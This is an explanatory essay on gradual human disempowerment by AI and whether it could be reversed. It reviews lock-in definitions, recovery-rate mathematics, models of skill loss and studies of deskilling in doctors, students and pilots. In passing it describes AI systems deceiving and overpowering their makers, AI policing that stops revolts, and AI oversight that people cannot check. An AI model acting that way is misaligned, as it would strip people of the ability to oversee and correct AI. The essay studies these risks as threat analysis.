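# Whether a humanity that has lost its influence to AI could ever regain it

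## How people could lose influence without anyone seizing it

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over society as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people, without any seizure of power. Influence here means people's practical ability to shape important outcomes and to revise the arrangements they live under. A firm hands its bookkeeping to AI because AI is cheaper, a ministry does the same with its casework, and after enough such decisions, each of them reasonable, people have little say in how their societies run. Most work on catastrophic risk from AI concerns more sudden events, such as an attacker building a weapon with an AI system's help, or an AI system deceiving its makers and then overpowering them, but gradual disempowerment can happen without either.

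In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society ever better at getting what it can measure. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell imagined automated companies that trade mainly with one another until they have no commercial reason to protect human well-being. In January 2025 Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment*, which drew on both for a single argument about the economy, the state and culture, and added that people's loss of influence would be permanent.

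### Votes, purchases and being needed

Large institutions serve people, to the extent that they do, partly because people pressure them to by voting, choosing what to buy, going on strike, boycotting companies or giving money to causes, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the voting and buying, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

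Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and wages and other payments for labor have made up about 60 percent for over a century. People mostly make things for other people, who buy them with money they earn by working. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, the farmers, shippers and baristas who produce a cup of coffee act mostly out of self-interest and need not care about the person who drinks it. The drinker gets coffee because they have money, and they have money mainly because somebody pays for their work.

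States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials to carry out policy. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A ruler who wants a motivated army and a workforce that can compete abroad has a reason to build schools and extend political rights, whatever the ruler thinks of the people. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and the countries became democracies about two generations later. Even a government that holds no elections needs police officers to turn up for work and follow orders, and they can refuse.

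Culture is the least clear-cut of the three cases. Ideas and customs have so far spread only through the people who hold them, so a creed that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how much harm it could do.

Institutions that depended on people still harmed them, and the paper mentions seized property, revoked rights and genocide. It claims only that institutions have been "fairly aligned" with what people want, and that regimes that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they still relied on human effort. History supports this, but only for states that needed their citizens to some degree. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, but no state's dependence has ever fallen to zero, so any claim about what would happen at zero is an extrapolation.

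### What changes when AI does the work

Earlier machines replaced people in particular tasks but left other tasks for them to move into. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to know which sum to do and what the result means. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI differs because it can increasingly both do the sum and decide that it is worth doing. If AI comes to do nearly all mental work better and more cheaply than people, displaced workers can't move into more complex occupations, and institutions lose their reason to look after them.

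When people are needed less, their votes and purchases weaken too, because much of their force came from that need. People who earn less can buy less, unless somebody redistributes the proceeds, and firms make what paying customers want. A strike does an employer little harm when AI can do the strikers' jobs.

Votes depend less on work, because a vote is a legal right that does not lapse when the voter loses a job. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people can keep the right to vote while their votes decide less. Politicians may come to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Other AI systems may then apply those laws, and the body of rules may be too complex for voters to follow or criticize. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that rights become easier to take away, because a government that draws its revenue from AI and staffs its police with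 AI risks very little when it rolls back civil liberties.

The second reply is weaker than it looks, because a government that could easily withdraw a right may have no motive to do so, and many governments leave powerless minorities alone. The paper does suggest some motives, chiefly rivalry between states and the attraction of order and control, but these would affect some governments much more than others. The first reply is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on ill will and seems to apply to well-meaning institutions as much as to harsh ones.

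A well-meaning government could make voting meaningless in this way as easily as a harsh one could. Institutions could drift away from what people want even if every AI system did exactly what its instructions asked.

People would go along with this mostly because holding out would put them at a disadvantage. A firm that keeps people in charge of its investments and supply chains decides more slowly than a rival that does not. Training a human expert takes years, whereas copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers of people also pay social contributions and follow safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Workers who expect a machine to take over an occupation stop training for it, which speeds up the handover. Governments face rivals abroad, and may also like that AI officials form no factions of their own. There is a similar pull in private life, since an AI companion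 is more patient than most friends. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that those who resist will lose out to those who do not, and that trouble in one system will spread to the others.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People could lose influence and still live well. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, one of two outcomes they distinguish. For example, a country could have low crime, good hospitals, no hunger and a generous public income for everyone, and be doing better than ever by the usual statistics. Yet its citizens would vote every four years for politicians who pass the laws that AI systems recommend, and most of the economy would consist of computing projects that no citizen asked for or could explain.

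In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs. The same country might sell its farmland and electricity to data centers, which can pay more than its people can. Because AI is cheap to run, a family there could have endless entertainment for almost nothing but be unable to afford to heat its home. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this condition to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence.

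A hypothetical example shows how the first condition can turn into the second. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which people buy 70 for their own use, roughly the American proportion. AI then raises output to 1,000 units, while people's purchases rise to 140. They buy twice as much as before, but their share of output has dropped from 70 percent to 14. Suppose AI-run firms, meaning firms whose decisions and daily work AI systems mainly carry out, then bid up the price of land and energy threefold. People's doubled income now buys a third less of both than it did at the start, even though total output has not fallen, because other buyers want the same scarce resources and can outbid them.

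The step depends on whether AI-run firms compete with people for the same resources, and on whether anyone with the power to reserve a share for people does so. But a population in the first condition can do little to ensure that someone does.

### The claim that the loss would last

Kulveit and colleagues warn in their abstract of an "effectively irreversible" loss of influence, and in their summary they call the disempowerment "global and permanent". They are more guarded in their conclusion, where they say humanity could potentially end up in a position from which recovery is impossible. *Position*, the version of the paper for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, keeps both stronger phrases.

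"Gradual Disempowerment" classifies the process it describes as an existential catastrophe, the same category as human extinction, because it predicts an irrecoverable loss of humanity's potential. If people could regain their influence after a century, the episode would be a very bad period of history, perhaps one of the worst, but not an existential catastrophe. Disempowerment is therefore permanent only if people lose every realistic means of restoring their influence, as well as the influence itself.

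Nearly all of the argument concerns how people lose influence, rather than whether they could regain it. Competition explains why a firm replaces its staff with AI, and the fact that AI is cheap to copy explains why investors prefer the firm that does. These pressures can also make influence hard to regain. A firm that rehired human managers would face the same rivals, and a country that gave up the gains from AI to restore its citizens' influence might fall behind countries that did not. One firm or country would therefore struggle to go back alone while the competition continues. The argument leaves open whether all of them could go back together, and whether people would regain influence if the competition ended.

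Two passages come closer to describing a barrier. One concerns revolt, which Kulveit and colleagues regard as the population's last resort. A state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it put any pressure on the government, and no soldier or police officer would be in a position to refuse the order. If such policing worked, it would close off a route that has been open for most of history, but it would not by itself rule out a court ruling, an election, or a government changing its mind. The other passage concerns oversight. AI decisions may be too complex for people to review, and any review may itself rely on AI. That is a serious difficulty, but relying on AI for review rules out recovery only if people cannot tell whether the reviewing system is reliable.

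Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, limiting how much AI systems acquire, strengthening democratic control, and studying how to keep a whole civilization in line with human interests. People would have to do all of this while they still have the influence to do it. The paper lists as an open research question where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence becomes "critically compromised". Leaving that open is reasonable in a paper meant to raise an alarm, but it means the paper gives much less support for calling the loss "irreversible" than for its account of how the loss would happen.

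Humanity's loss of influence is still hypothetical at the end of 2026, although AI systems can now take on long pieces of work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), a report from the testing organization METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR originally found that the length of task leading models could complete doubled every four months. Its update found that some abilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment than at coding. Delegation, the share of tasks that people actually hand over to AI, is more uneven than capability. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues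 found that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses its agent Codex, while adoption elsewhere is lower and patchier, though the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on how quickly AI capabilities improve. If they are right, people have more time to notice a loss of influence and act on it. But slow change could also delay recovery, since an agency that takes twenty years to hand its work to AI may need as long to take it back. If the handover were complete and people had lost their influence, what would stop them from reversing it?

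## What makes a loss of influence irreversible

Calling a loss of influence irreversible could mean that recovery is impossible, that it is possible but would take too much time or too many resources, or that whoever holds power could bring it about but never will. People might be equally stuck in all three cases, but an argument for one claim does little to support the others, and each would be false under different conditions.

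### Impossible, too costly, or refused

Few losses in human affairs are strictly impossible to reverse. Examples are the extinction of a people and the loss of a language that left no speakers and no records. To claim that a living population can never regain its influence, one has to rule out every way it could do so, including strikes, elections and help from abroad, not only the revolts that AI policing might stop.

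Writers often fail to distinguish a loss that cannot be reversed from one that could be reversed only with great sacrifice. This happens in research on loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts, described such scenarios as having "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The older wording concerns what people know, since a path may exist that nobody has found yet. The newer wording groups two different situations together. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* separates them and bases its whole scheme for handling incidents on the difference, which makes sense because a government that could still regain control must decide whether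 to make the sacrifice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compares definitions from across the field and finds that they disagree even on whether control must be hard to regain. The definition in the European Commission's code of practice, for example, does not necessarily imply that it must.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a recovery that is possible but too expensive. Public agencies under pressure to respond to the latest crisis keep moving money and analysts away from long-term work, until they can no longer do it. An agency could in theory rebuild the expertise, but rebuilding would compete for money with emergencies and AI systems, so a rational agency would never fund it. Sahoo calls this loss irreversible, and reports simulations in which human capacity falls past this point within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to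 35 if governments adopt some of the standard safeguards. Those figures come from the model's assumptions, not from measurements of real agencies. The conclusion also holds only while rebuilding stays expensive and budgets stay tight, so a country that was rich or frightened enough might still pay to rebuild.

Arrangements that are hard to reverse can become easier to reverse over time. *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency* (Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues, 2023) reviews how different disciplines explain arrangements that people struggle to leave. Political scientists study decisions that become "too costly to reverse" because of when and in what order governments made them. The best-known case in the review is fossil fuels, where technology, institutions and social habits reinforce one another. Yet Britain, which had burned coal for electricity since 1882, closed its last coal-fired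 power station in 2024.

People may fail to regain influence solely because those in power refuse to give it back. For example, a government that runs on AI might be able to hold a binding referendum on its constitution next month at little expense, but if it never chose to, its citizens would remain without influence. In the past, such refusals have depended on particular rulers, who eventually died. King Juan Carlos inherited Franco's powers over Spain in 1975, and three years later the country had a democratic constitution. A refusal is permanent only if every successor also refuses or the ruler is never replaced.

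### Lock-in and permanent disempowerment

People who study the very long run usually discuss permanence as "lock-in". In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) describes the loss of humanity's potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". That set includes extinction, the unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and a dystopia in which civilization is intact but has little or no value. Ord defines lock-in as happening when key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change", but this definition does not specify for whom.

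The two main responses to that difficulty both come from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman reject Ord's definition because anyone who applies it has to specify which people or systems count and what options each of them has. This is awkward for an AI system built to dislike a certain change, because the system may have every practical means of making the change while its design more or less guarantees that it won't. They instead define lock-in in terms of uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. They measure this uncertainty by the forecast of an extremely well-informed observer who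 had watched millions of civilizations like ours but would still have to treat the weather as random.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill calls the uncertainty definition the best available. He objects to the older idea of lock-in as a state that society cannot leave, because it excludes rulers who arrange society to their liking and could change their minds at any time but never do. He thinks these are among the central cases. Defining lock-in as any state that will probably persist doesn't quite work either. A society that swings forever between boom and bust never stays in one state, yet its range of possible futures may be very narrow. The uncertainty definition has no sharp boundary, because nobody can say exactly how much uncertainty has to disappear before a society is locked in.

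The uncertainty definition is especially useful for gradual disempowerment because it treats an endless refusal to return people's influence the same way as an impossibility of returning it. In both cases, people never get their influence back. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that the definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze society from a thoughtful society that is open to changing its mind but unlikely to do so. Suppose AI systems make nearly every public decision in two countries for a million years. In the first, citizens could take the decisions back by a simple vote, but each generation prefers not to. In the second, citizens have no such vote. The well-informed observer could predict both futures equally well, but only the second country's citizens have lost their influence, because influence includes the ability to revise the arrangements one lives under.

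Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilization's long-term course and the realistic mechanisms for restoring it. Relying heavily on AI does not meet this definition, and neither does a temporary transfer of control. People can have influence without supervising every decision, provided they can challenge decisions and change the rules in practice as well as on paper.

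A workable definition of a "realistic" route to recovery is one with more than a negligible chance of succeeding in the time humanity has left. Counting every possible route would make disempowerment permanent only when recovery is impossible, while excluding all very difficult routes would treat a hard recovery as no recovery. Under the workable definition, a ruler's change of heart also counts as a route, because people would regain their influence even though they don't control whether it happens.

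Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that a failure to recover by some date does not show that the loss is permanent. A population that has been without influence for 500 years might regain it in year 501. To call the loss permanent, one has to explain why the routes back would stay closed.

### Losses that outlast their causes

If a gust of wind blows a front door shut and it locks, the person outside needs a key even after the wind drops. The locked door is an example of hysteresis, a change that stays in place after its cause has gone. If the door has no lock and a steady gale is holding it closed, the person is just as stuck, but can walk in as soon as the gale ends.

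Humanity's loss of influence may or may not outlast its cause. If firms refuse to rehire people only because their rivals would undercut them, people could return once that competition stopped. If nobody remembers how to do the work by then, something more would have to happen. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026), which models how people's abilities change when they use AI, calls this "structural hysteresis, not merely slow adjustment". Waiting is enough when recovery is merely slow, but it would not reverse this kind of loss.

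A loss of influence shows hysteresis if it persists after its cause is gone. Such a loss can still be reversed if humanity has another way to regain influence. A loss without hysteresis can also be permanent if its cause never goes away.

### How fast the chance of recovery has to fall

The recovery rate, the chance per year that a disempowered population regains influence, can express all three meanings of "irreversible". If recovery is impossible, the rate is zero. If recovery requires too great a sacrifice, the rate is the chance that somebody makes that sacrifice in a given year. If the powerful refuse to allow recovery, the rate is the chance that they relent or lose power in a given year. Nobody can measure the rate for a condition that has never occurred, so the figures here are only illustrations, but they show how much one has to assume to call a loss of influence permanent.

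If a disempowered population has a constant 0.1 percent chance of recovering each year, the chance that it still has not recovered after *n* years is 0.999^*n*. That is 37 percent after 1,000 years and about 0.005 percent after 10,000. In *Survival Strategies*, Eubanks (2008) applies the same arithmetic to anything that might or might not last, from the data on a hard drive to a civilization. If the yearly chance of ending is constant, however small, the chance of lasting forever is zero. A low recovery rate is therefore not enough to make disempowerment permanent.

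The rate also has to fall. Suppose that it starts at 1 percent, ten times higher than before, but halves every 20 years. If *r*(*t*) is the rate at time *t*, and the rate falls smoothly, then

$$P(\text{no recovery ever}) = e^{-\int_0^\infty r(t)\,dt} = e^{-0.01 \times 20/\ln 2} \approx 0.75$$

The population has a 75 percent chance of never recovering. Its chance of recovering at any point in an infinite future is about the same as its chance over 29 years if the rate of recovery stayed at its starting level, a measure Eubanks calls "years at risk". If it hasn't recovered after a century, its chance of ever recovering is less than 1 percent.

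The table gives the chance that a population is still without influence after a given time.

| Recovery rate | After 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year, constant | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1% a year, halving every 20 years | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| 1% a year, halving every 100 years | 49% | 24% | 24% |

After a century, the loss looks most permanent under the constant rate, but after 10,000 years that is the only one of the three rates under which nearly everyone has recovered. A century without recovery would therefore be only weak evidence about which kind of world people were in. Someone who initially thought a rate of zero and a constant rate of 1 percent a year equally likely should, after that century, put the chance of zero at 73 percent. But the same century would be very little evidence against a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year.

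The exact condition for permanence comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to happen. The condition depends on the event's rate, added up over all future time. If the total grows without limit, the event eventually happens. If the total levels off, some cases never have the event, as *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains in a review of research on human lifespans. Statisticians sometimes call the share of such cases the cure fraction. Here the event is regaining influence, so the cure fraction would be the share of populations that never recover.

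Even if the yearly chance of regaining influence keeps falling, people will eventually regain it unless that chance falls fast enough. MacAskill describes leaders who can very probably hold power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that the leaders have a 10 percent chance of falling in each stage, and make the generous assumption that people regain influence when they do. Because each stage lasts twice as long as the one before, the yearly risk to the leaders roughly halves each time, but the risk per stage stays the same. About 35 percent of such regimes would survive ten stages, or some 10,000 years, and about 12 percent would survive twenty, or around 10 million years, but all of them would eventually fall. If the risk per stage also halved each time, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, about 81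 percent would last forever. To keep power forever, MacAskill's leaders therefore need each stage to be safer than the last as well as longer, though a regime that lasted 10 million years would be effectively permanent for the people living under it.

The recovery rate could also drop all at once. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. A population with a constant 0.1 percent chance a year of regaining influence, and a 0.3 percent chance a year that its institutions become too stable to dislodge, would regain influence first in only one case out of four. A population that recovers could likewise lose its influence again unless the recovery was itself stable. The simple calculations above treat recovery as final.

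Even a very small constant chance of an outside shock that restores human influence would keep the loss from being strictly permanent. Eubanks illustrates this with backup copies of data. Adding one copy a year gives the data a real chance of surviving forever, but not if there is a constant yearly chance that a comet destroys all the copies at once. If the yearly chance of regaining influence starts at 1 percent and halves every 20 years, the chance of never regaining it is 75 percent. With a constant 0.01 percent a year added, the chance of still being without influence is 68 percent after 1,000 years, 28 percent after 10,000 and practically zero after 100,000. However, the shock would have to leave people alive and able to take over, and a comet large enough to destroy every data center probably would not.

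Disempowerment can be permanent even if no barrier to recovery lasts forever, because the barrier only has to last for the time humanity has left. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count values as locked in even if the lock-in ends after millions of years, provided it greatly affects how good humanity's future is. Over millions of years, though, even a one-in-100,000 chance of recovery each year would make recovery likely if it stayed constant.

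### Four questions about each mechanism

Anyone who claims that a mechanism would make disempowerment permanent therefore has to explain why the recovery rate would be low and keep falling. Four questions help check whether they have.

1. Does the loss outlast its cause? If it doesn't, people recover when the cause ends, and the claim of permanence depends entirely on the cause never ending.

2. Can the people affected remove the cause? They may be able to do so only together, for example through a law that binds every competing firm.

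3. Does repair need the consent of whoever now holds power? People who have lost a skill can often practice it again without asking anyone. People who have lost a legal right usually need a government to restore it, and then the recovery rate can be no higher than the chance that the government agrees or falls.

4. Does repair get harder with time? This matters most for permanence, because a difficulty that stays the same, however great, leaves a constant recovery rate. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) calls dependence on AI irreversible because, in its model, people regain lost abilities orders of magnitude more slowly than they lost them, but a very slow recovery is still a recovery. Repair can also get easier, for instance if better teaching methods appear or a regime grows careless. A mechanism with that tendency could keep people out of power for a very long time, but not permanently.

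## Loss of skills

If people won back the legal right to run their institutions, they would still need the skills to do so. A parliament could vote to take tax assessment back from an AI system, but the vote would change little if nobody knew how to assess a tax return.

The further the loss of skills has gone, the harder it would be to repair. A tax assessor who has left the work to AI for five years could probably recover the skill within months, because people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. If colleges stop training assessors, young people would need the full training, but retired assessors could still give it. Once the last of them has died, learners would have only manuals and old case files, which may not be enough because experienced workers know a good deal that they never write down. Learners might then have to rediscover the missing steps by trial and error.

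An assessor who qualifies today at 25 will retire in about 40 years and may live for another 20. If nobody trained after today, the people who could teach the skill would die off over about 60 years. Recovery would get steadily harder during that time, as the claim that the loss is permanent requires. After that, no teachers would be left, though the records could still decay.

### A model with a tipping point

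In *The enrichment paradox*, the engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han describe the loss of skill with an equation:

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = a(H+e)(1-H)(1-D) - bHD$$

*H* is a population's skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and *D* is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The term before the minus sign is learning. It includes the factor (1 − *D*) because people learn only from the tasks they still do themselves. The factor (*H* + *e*) makes learning faster for those who already know something. The small number *e*, usually 0.01, represents what education can do for people who know nothing. Without it, a population whose skill reached zero could never start learning again. The factor (1 − *H*) slows progress near mastery, and *a* sets the overall speed. The last term is forgetting, which happens at a rate *b* and increases with both skill and delegation.

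A second equation describes delegation. People hand over more work as long as the AI's ability, *K*, is above their own skill on the same scale, and they do so faster when everyone around them is doing it. The two equations form a feedback loop, because delegation reduces skill, and the wider gap between people and AI gives people more reason to delegate.

The engineers Park, Kim and Han simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at different levels of AI ability. With AI below 0.80, people kept more than 80 percent of full skill. At 0.85 they kept 59 percent, at 0.90 only 16 percent, and at 0.95 less than 5 percent. The drop was steepest near 0.85, which they call the "critical threshold". It moved between about 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the other settings. They also placed real AI models on the scale by dividing each model's score on professional and academic tests by an expert's. GPT-4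 scored 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 two years later. If the threshold is real and the tests are a fair guide, AI passed it some time ago.

Nobody has observed such a threshold, and the paper calls it "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". The sudden drop follows from the form of the equations, and the available data only cover how fast people forget.

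### Whether recovery would take centuries

The paper also says that a society that delegated for a decade "would require centuries of sustained AI-free practice to recover". This can be checked, because the equation has an exact solution when people delegate nothing. The time a population needs to get from no skill to half of full skill is

$$T = \frac{1}{a(1+e)}\ln\frac{1+2e}{e}$$

which is about 4.6/*a* when *e* is 0.01. So nearly everything depends on the learning rate *a*.

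The only value of *a* in the paper that comes from data is 0.013. Park, Kim and Han obtained it by fitting the equation to 15 countries' mathematics scores in PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, between 2003 and 2022. They give no unit, but since the scores and the figures for internet use that go with them are spaced in years, the rate is presumably per year. Recovery to half skill would then take about 350 years, or anywhere from 120 to 570 across the paper's margin of error. A more generous *e* doesn't help much. Raising it to 0.25, the paper's figure for individuals who retain traces of what they once knew, still leaves about 110 years. (The paper's own recovery times for its simulated society disagree with one another. One passage has 78 time units and another about 2,000, where the formula gives 92. The 2,000 appears to come from assuming that learning stays as slow as it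 is at the very start, whereas in the equation it speeds up as skill returns.)

The estimate of "centuries" does follow from the fitted rate, but that rate measures how fast national averages change, not how fast people learn. Every 15-year-old who sat the test had learned mathematics from nothing in about ten years. National averages hardly move because each year's pupils learn roughly as much as the last year's did, so an equation fitted to those averages will produce a very small *a* however quickly the pupils learn. If ordinary training takes a beginner to half of full competence in five years, *a* is about 0.9, some 70 times the fitted value.

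A second problem is that the same fit gives a forgetting rate of only 0.004 a year. At that rate, a population that handed every task to AI for a decade would lose only about 4 percent of its skill. Starting from the level the paper estimates for 2003, people would need about eight years without AI to make up the loss. One gets centuries of recovery from a decade of delegation only by combining fast forgetting, taken from short studies of individuals, with slow learning, taken from national averages over 20 years. No single dataset in the paper supports both.

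Delegation is a better reason to expect the loss to last. If people hand over every task, (1 − *D*) is zero and they learn nothing, whether *a* is large or small. As long as AI is better and cheaper, no individual or firm gains by taking tasks back. Making AI somewhat worse would not lead people to take tasks back either, since someone with no skill still does better by delegating to a mediocre system. In the model, whether a population ends up skilled can depend on whether it was skilled to begin with, even when the AI is the same.

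The model assumes that only a gap in ability and pressure from others affect whether people delegate, but people have other motives too. People still study chess seriously, although computers have beaten the best human players since 1997. Few people would assess tax returns for pleasure, but a population that wanted its influence back would have a reason to practice such work even if AI did it better.

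### When going back to practice is not enough

In Park, Kim and Han's equation, people who stop delegating always recover in the end. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, describes a loss that could outlast its cause. The quantity that declines in this model is "adaptive capacity", people's ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which *z* measures on a scale from 0 to 1:

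$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta s z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z$$

Here *s* is how much diagnosing, testing and experimenting people do for themselves, *η* is how fast that builds capacity, and *ρ* is how fast unused capacity fades. The exponent *γ* is important because Battu sets it above 1, which gives rebuilding increasing returns. People learn more from an hour of practice in a workplace that still has mentors and working routines than in one that has lost them.

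Suppose *γ* is 2. If an already low capacity halves, the same practice builds only about a quarter as much as before, while forgetting falls by half. The result is hysteresis, because below a certain level people lose capacity faster than practice rebuilds it, even if they give up AI and return to all their old habits.

For a numerical illustration, Battu sets *η* at 4 and *ρ* at 1, with *s* at 0.85 when people use no AI and 0.25 when they use it as much as they can. The level below which capacity no longer recovers by itself is then

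$$z_L = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{1-\frac{4\rho(1-s)}{\eta s}}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\sqrt{1-0.176}\right) \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percent of the maximum. A population that starts at 95 percent and uses AI to the full takes about 5.1 depreciation times to sink that low, where one depreciation time is how long a wholly unused ability takes to fade to 37 percent. If that is ten years, people have about half a century to change course. By then nearly everyone who had worked without AI would have retired.

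Once capacity has fallen below the threshold, people would need a deliberate effort, such as apprenticeships or protected practice, to raise it again. With these numbers the effort is small, since a core of competent people amounting to about 5 percent of the old capacity would be enough for the rest to recover, though slowly at first. But the threshold is 4.6 percent only if people give up AI completely. If they went back to half of full AI use, it would be 29 percent. Above 58 percent of full use, capacity declines from any starting point. A country that tried to rebuild its skills while using AI for most of its work could therefore spend a great deal on apprenticeships and then lose the gains.

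Battu chose these figures to show the mechanism, not as estimates, and the lasting loss depends on the assumption of increasing returns. With an exponent below 1, capacity would return smoothly. The assumption is plausible for work that people learn from one another in organizations, such as surgery or running a ministry, but less plausible for skills that someone can learn alone from a book. Battu proposes a test that would bring groups to the same final level of AI use by different routes and check whether the groups with heavier past use cope worse with new problems. In the model, capacity would rise with AI use if the AI system increased how much people explore, which it could do by making them offer their own diagnosis before it shows an answer.

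### What happened to doctors, students and pilots

Measured losses of skill are much smaller than any in the models. The best-known case comes from Poland, where four clinics introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 that marks suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors used the system on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared only the examinations done without it, 795 in the three months before it was introduced and 648 in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. The margin of error for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage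 points.

Lost skill may not explain all of the drop in adenoma detection, though losing a fifth of it in three months would be alarming among doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but that adjustment could not account for everything that changed. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, fewer than before they had any AI, whereas randomized trials of such systems usually show an increase of about 8 percentage points. Something other than lost skill may therefore have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

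Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. If so, they would have much less to relearn than doctors who could no longer recognize an adenoma. The study could not show how quickly the doctors might improve again, because the clinics kept using AI throughout. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

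*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more in 28.3 percent of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, but this was also not a clear change after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' detection rate may have declined modestly, but probably not by as much as in Poland.

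Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear after doctors stop using AI. Their results are also consistent with the simpler possibility that the doctors never lost any skill, because nobody tested them without AI during the months when they were using it. The trial also had little data on some of the less experienced doctors, three of whom did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. By then that group had a year or more of extra experience, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

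The evidence on students concerns skills that people fail to acquire. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils worked through practice problems and sat an exam on similar problems without help. Some classes practiced with only textbooks and notes, some had a chatbot built on GPT-4, and others had a version of the chatbot that was given the teachers' solutions and instructed to offer hints and withhold answers.

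Pupils with the plain chatbot did 48 percent better in practice than those with textbooks, but 17 percent worse in the exam. Most had asked it for the answers, although it got only about half of them right. Pupils in this group did not think they had learned any less. Those with the hint-giving version did 127 percent better in practice than the textbook group and about the same in the exam. A smaller trial by the AI company Anthropic found a similar effect. According to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 52 software engineers did a coding task and then took a quiz on it. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, while those without one averaged 67 percent.

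*The enrichment paradox* misreads the Turkish result as a measure of forgetting. The exam came straight after the practice and covered material that the pupils were still learning. The paper also says that pupils who kept up some practice "recovered fully", but those with the hint-giving chatbot had lost nothing to recover, and Bastani and colleagues report no later test of the others. The experiment does bear on permanence in another way, because a generation that learns like this would reach working life without the skills and without knowing that it lacked them.

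Pilots have long worked with automation. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. According to Werfelman's summary in *Use It or Lose It* (2015), the pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments well, even those who said they rarely practiced. They were worse at the mental tasks of flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Research from the 1970s on pilots returning from breaks had found much the same pattern. If this pattern holds for other work, the skills that matter most for influence are among the more fragile, because running an institution depends almost entirely on judgment.

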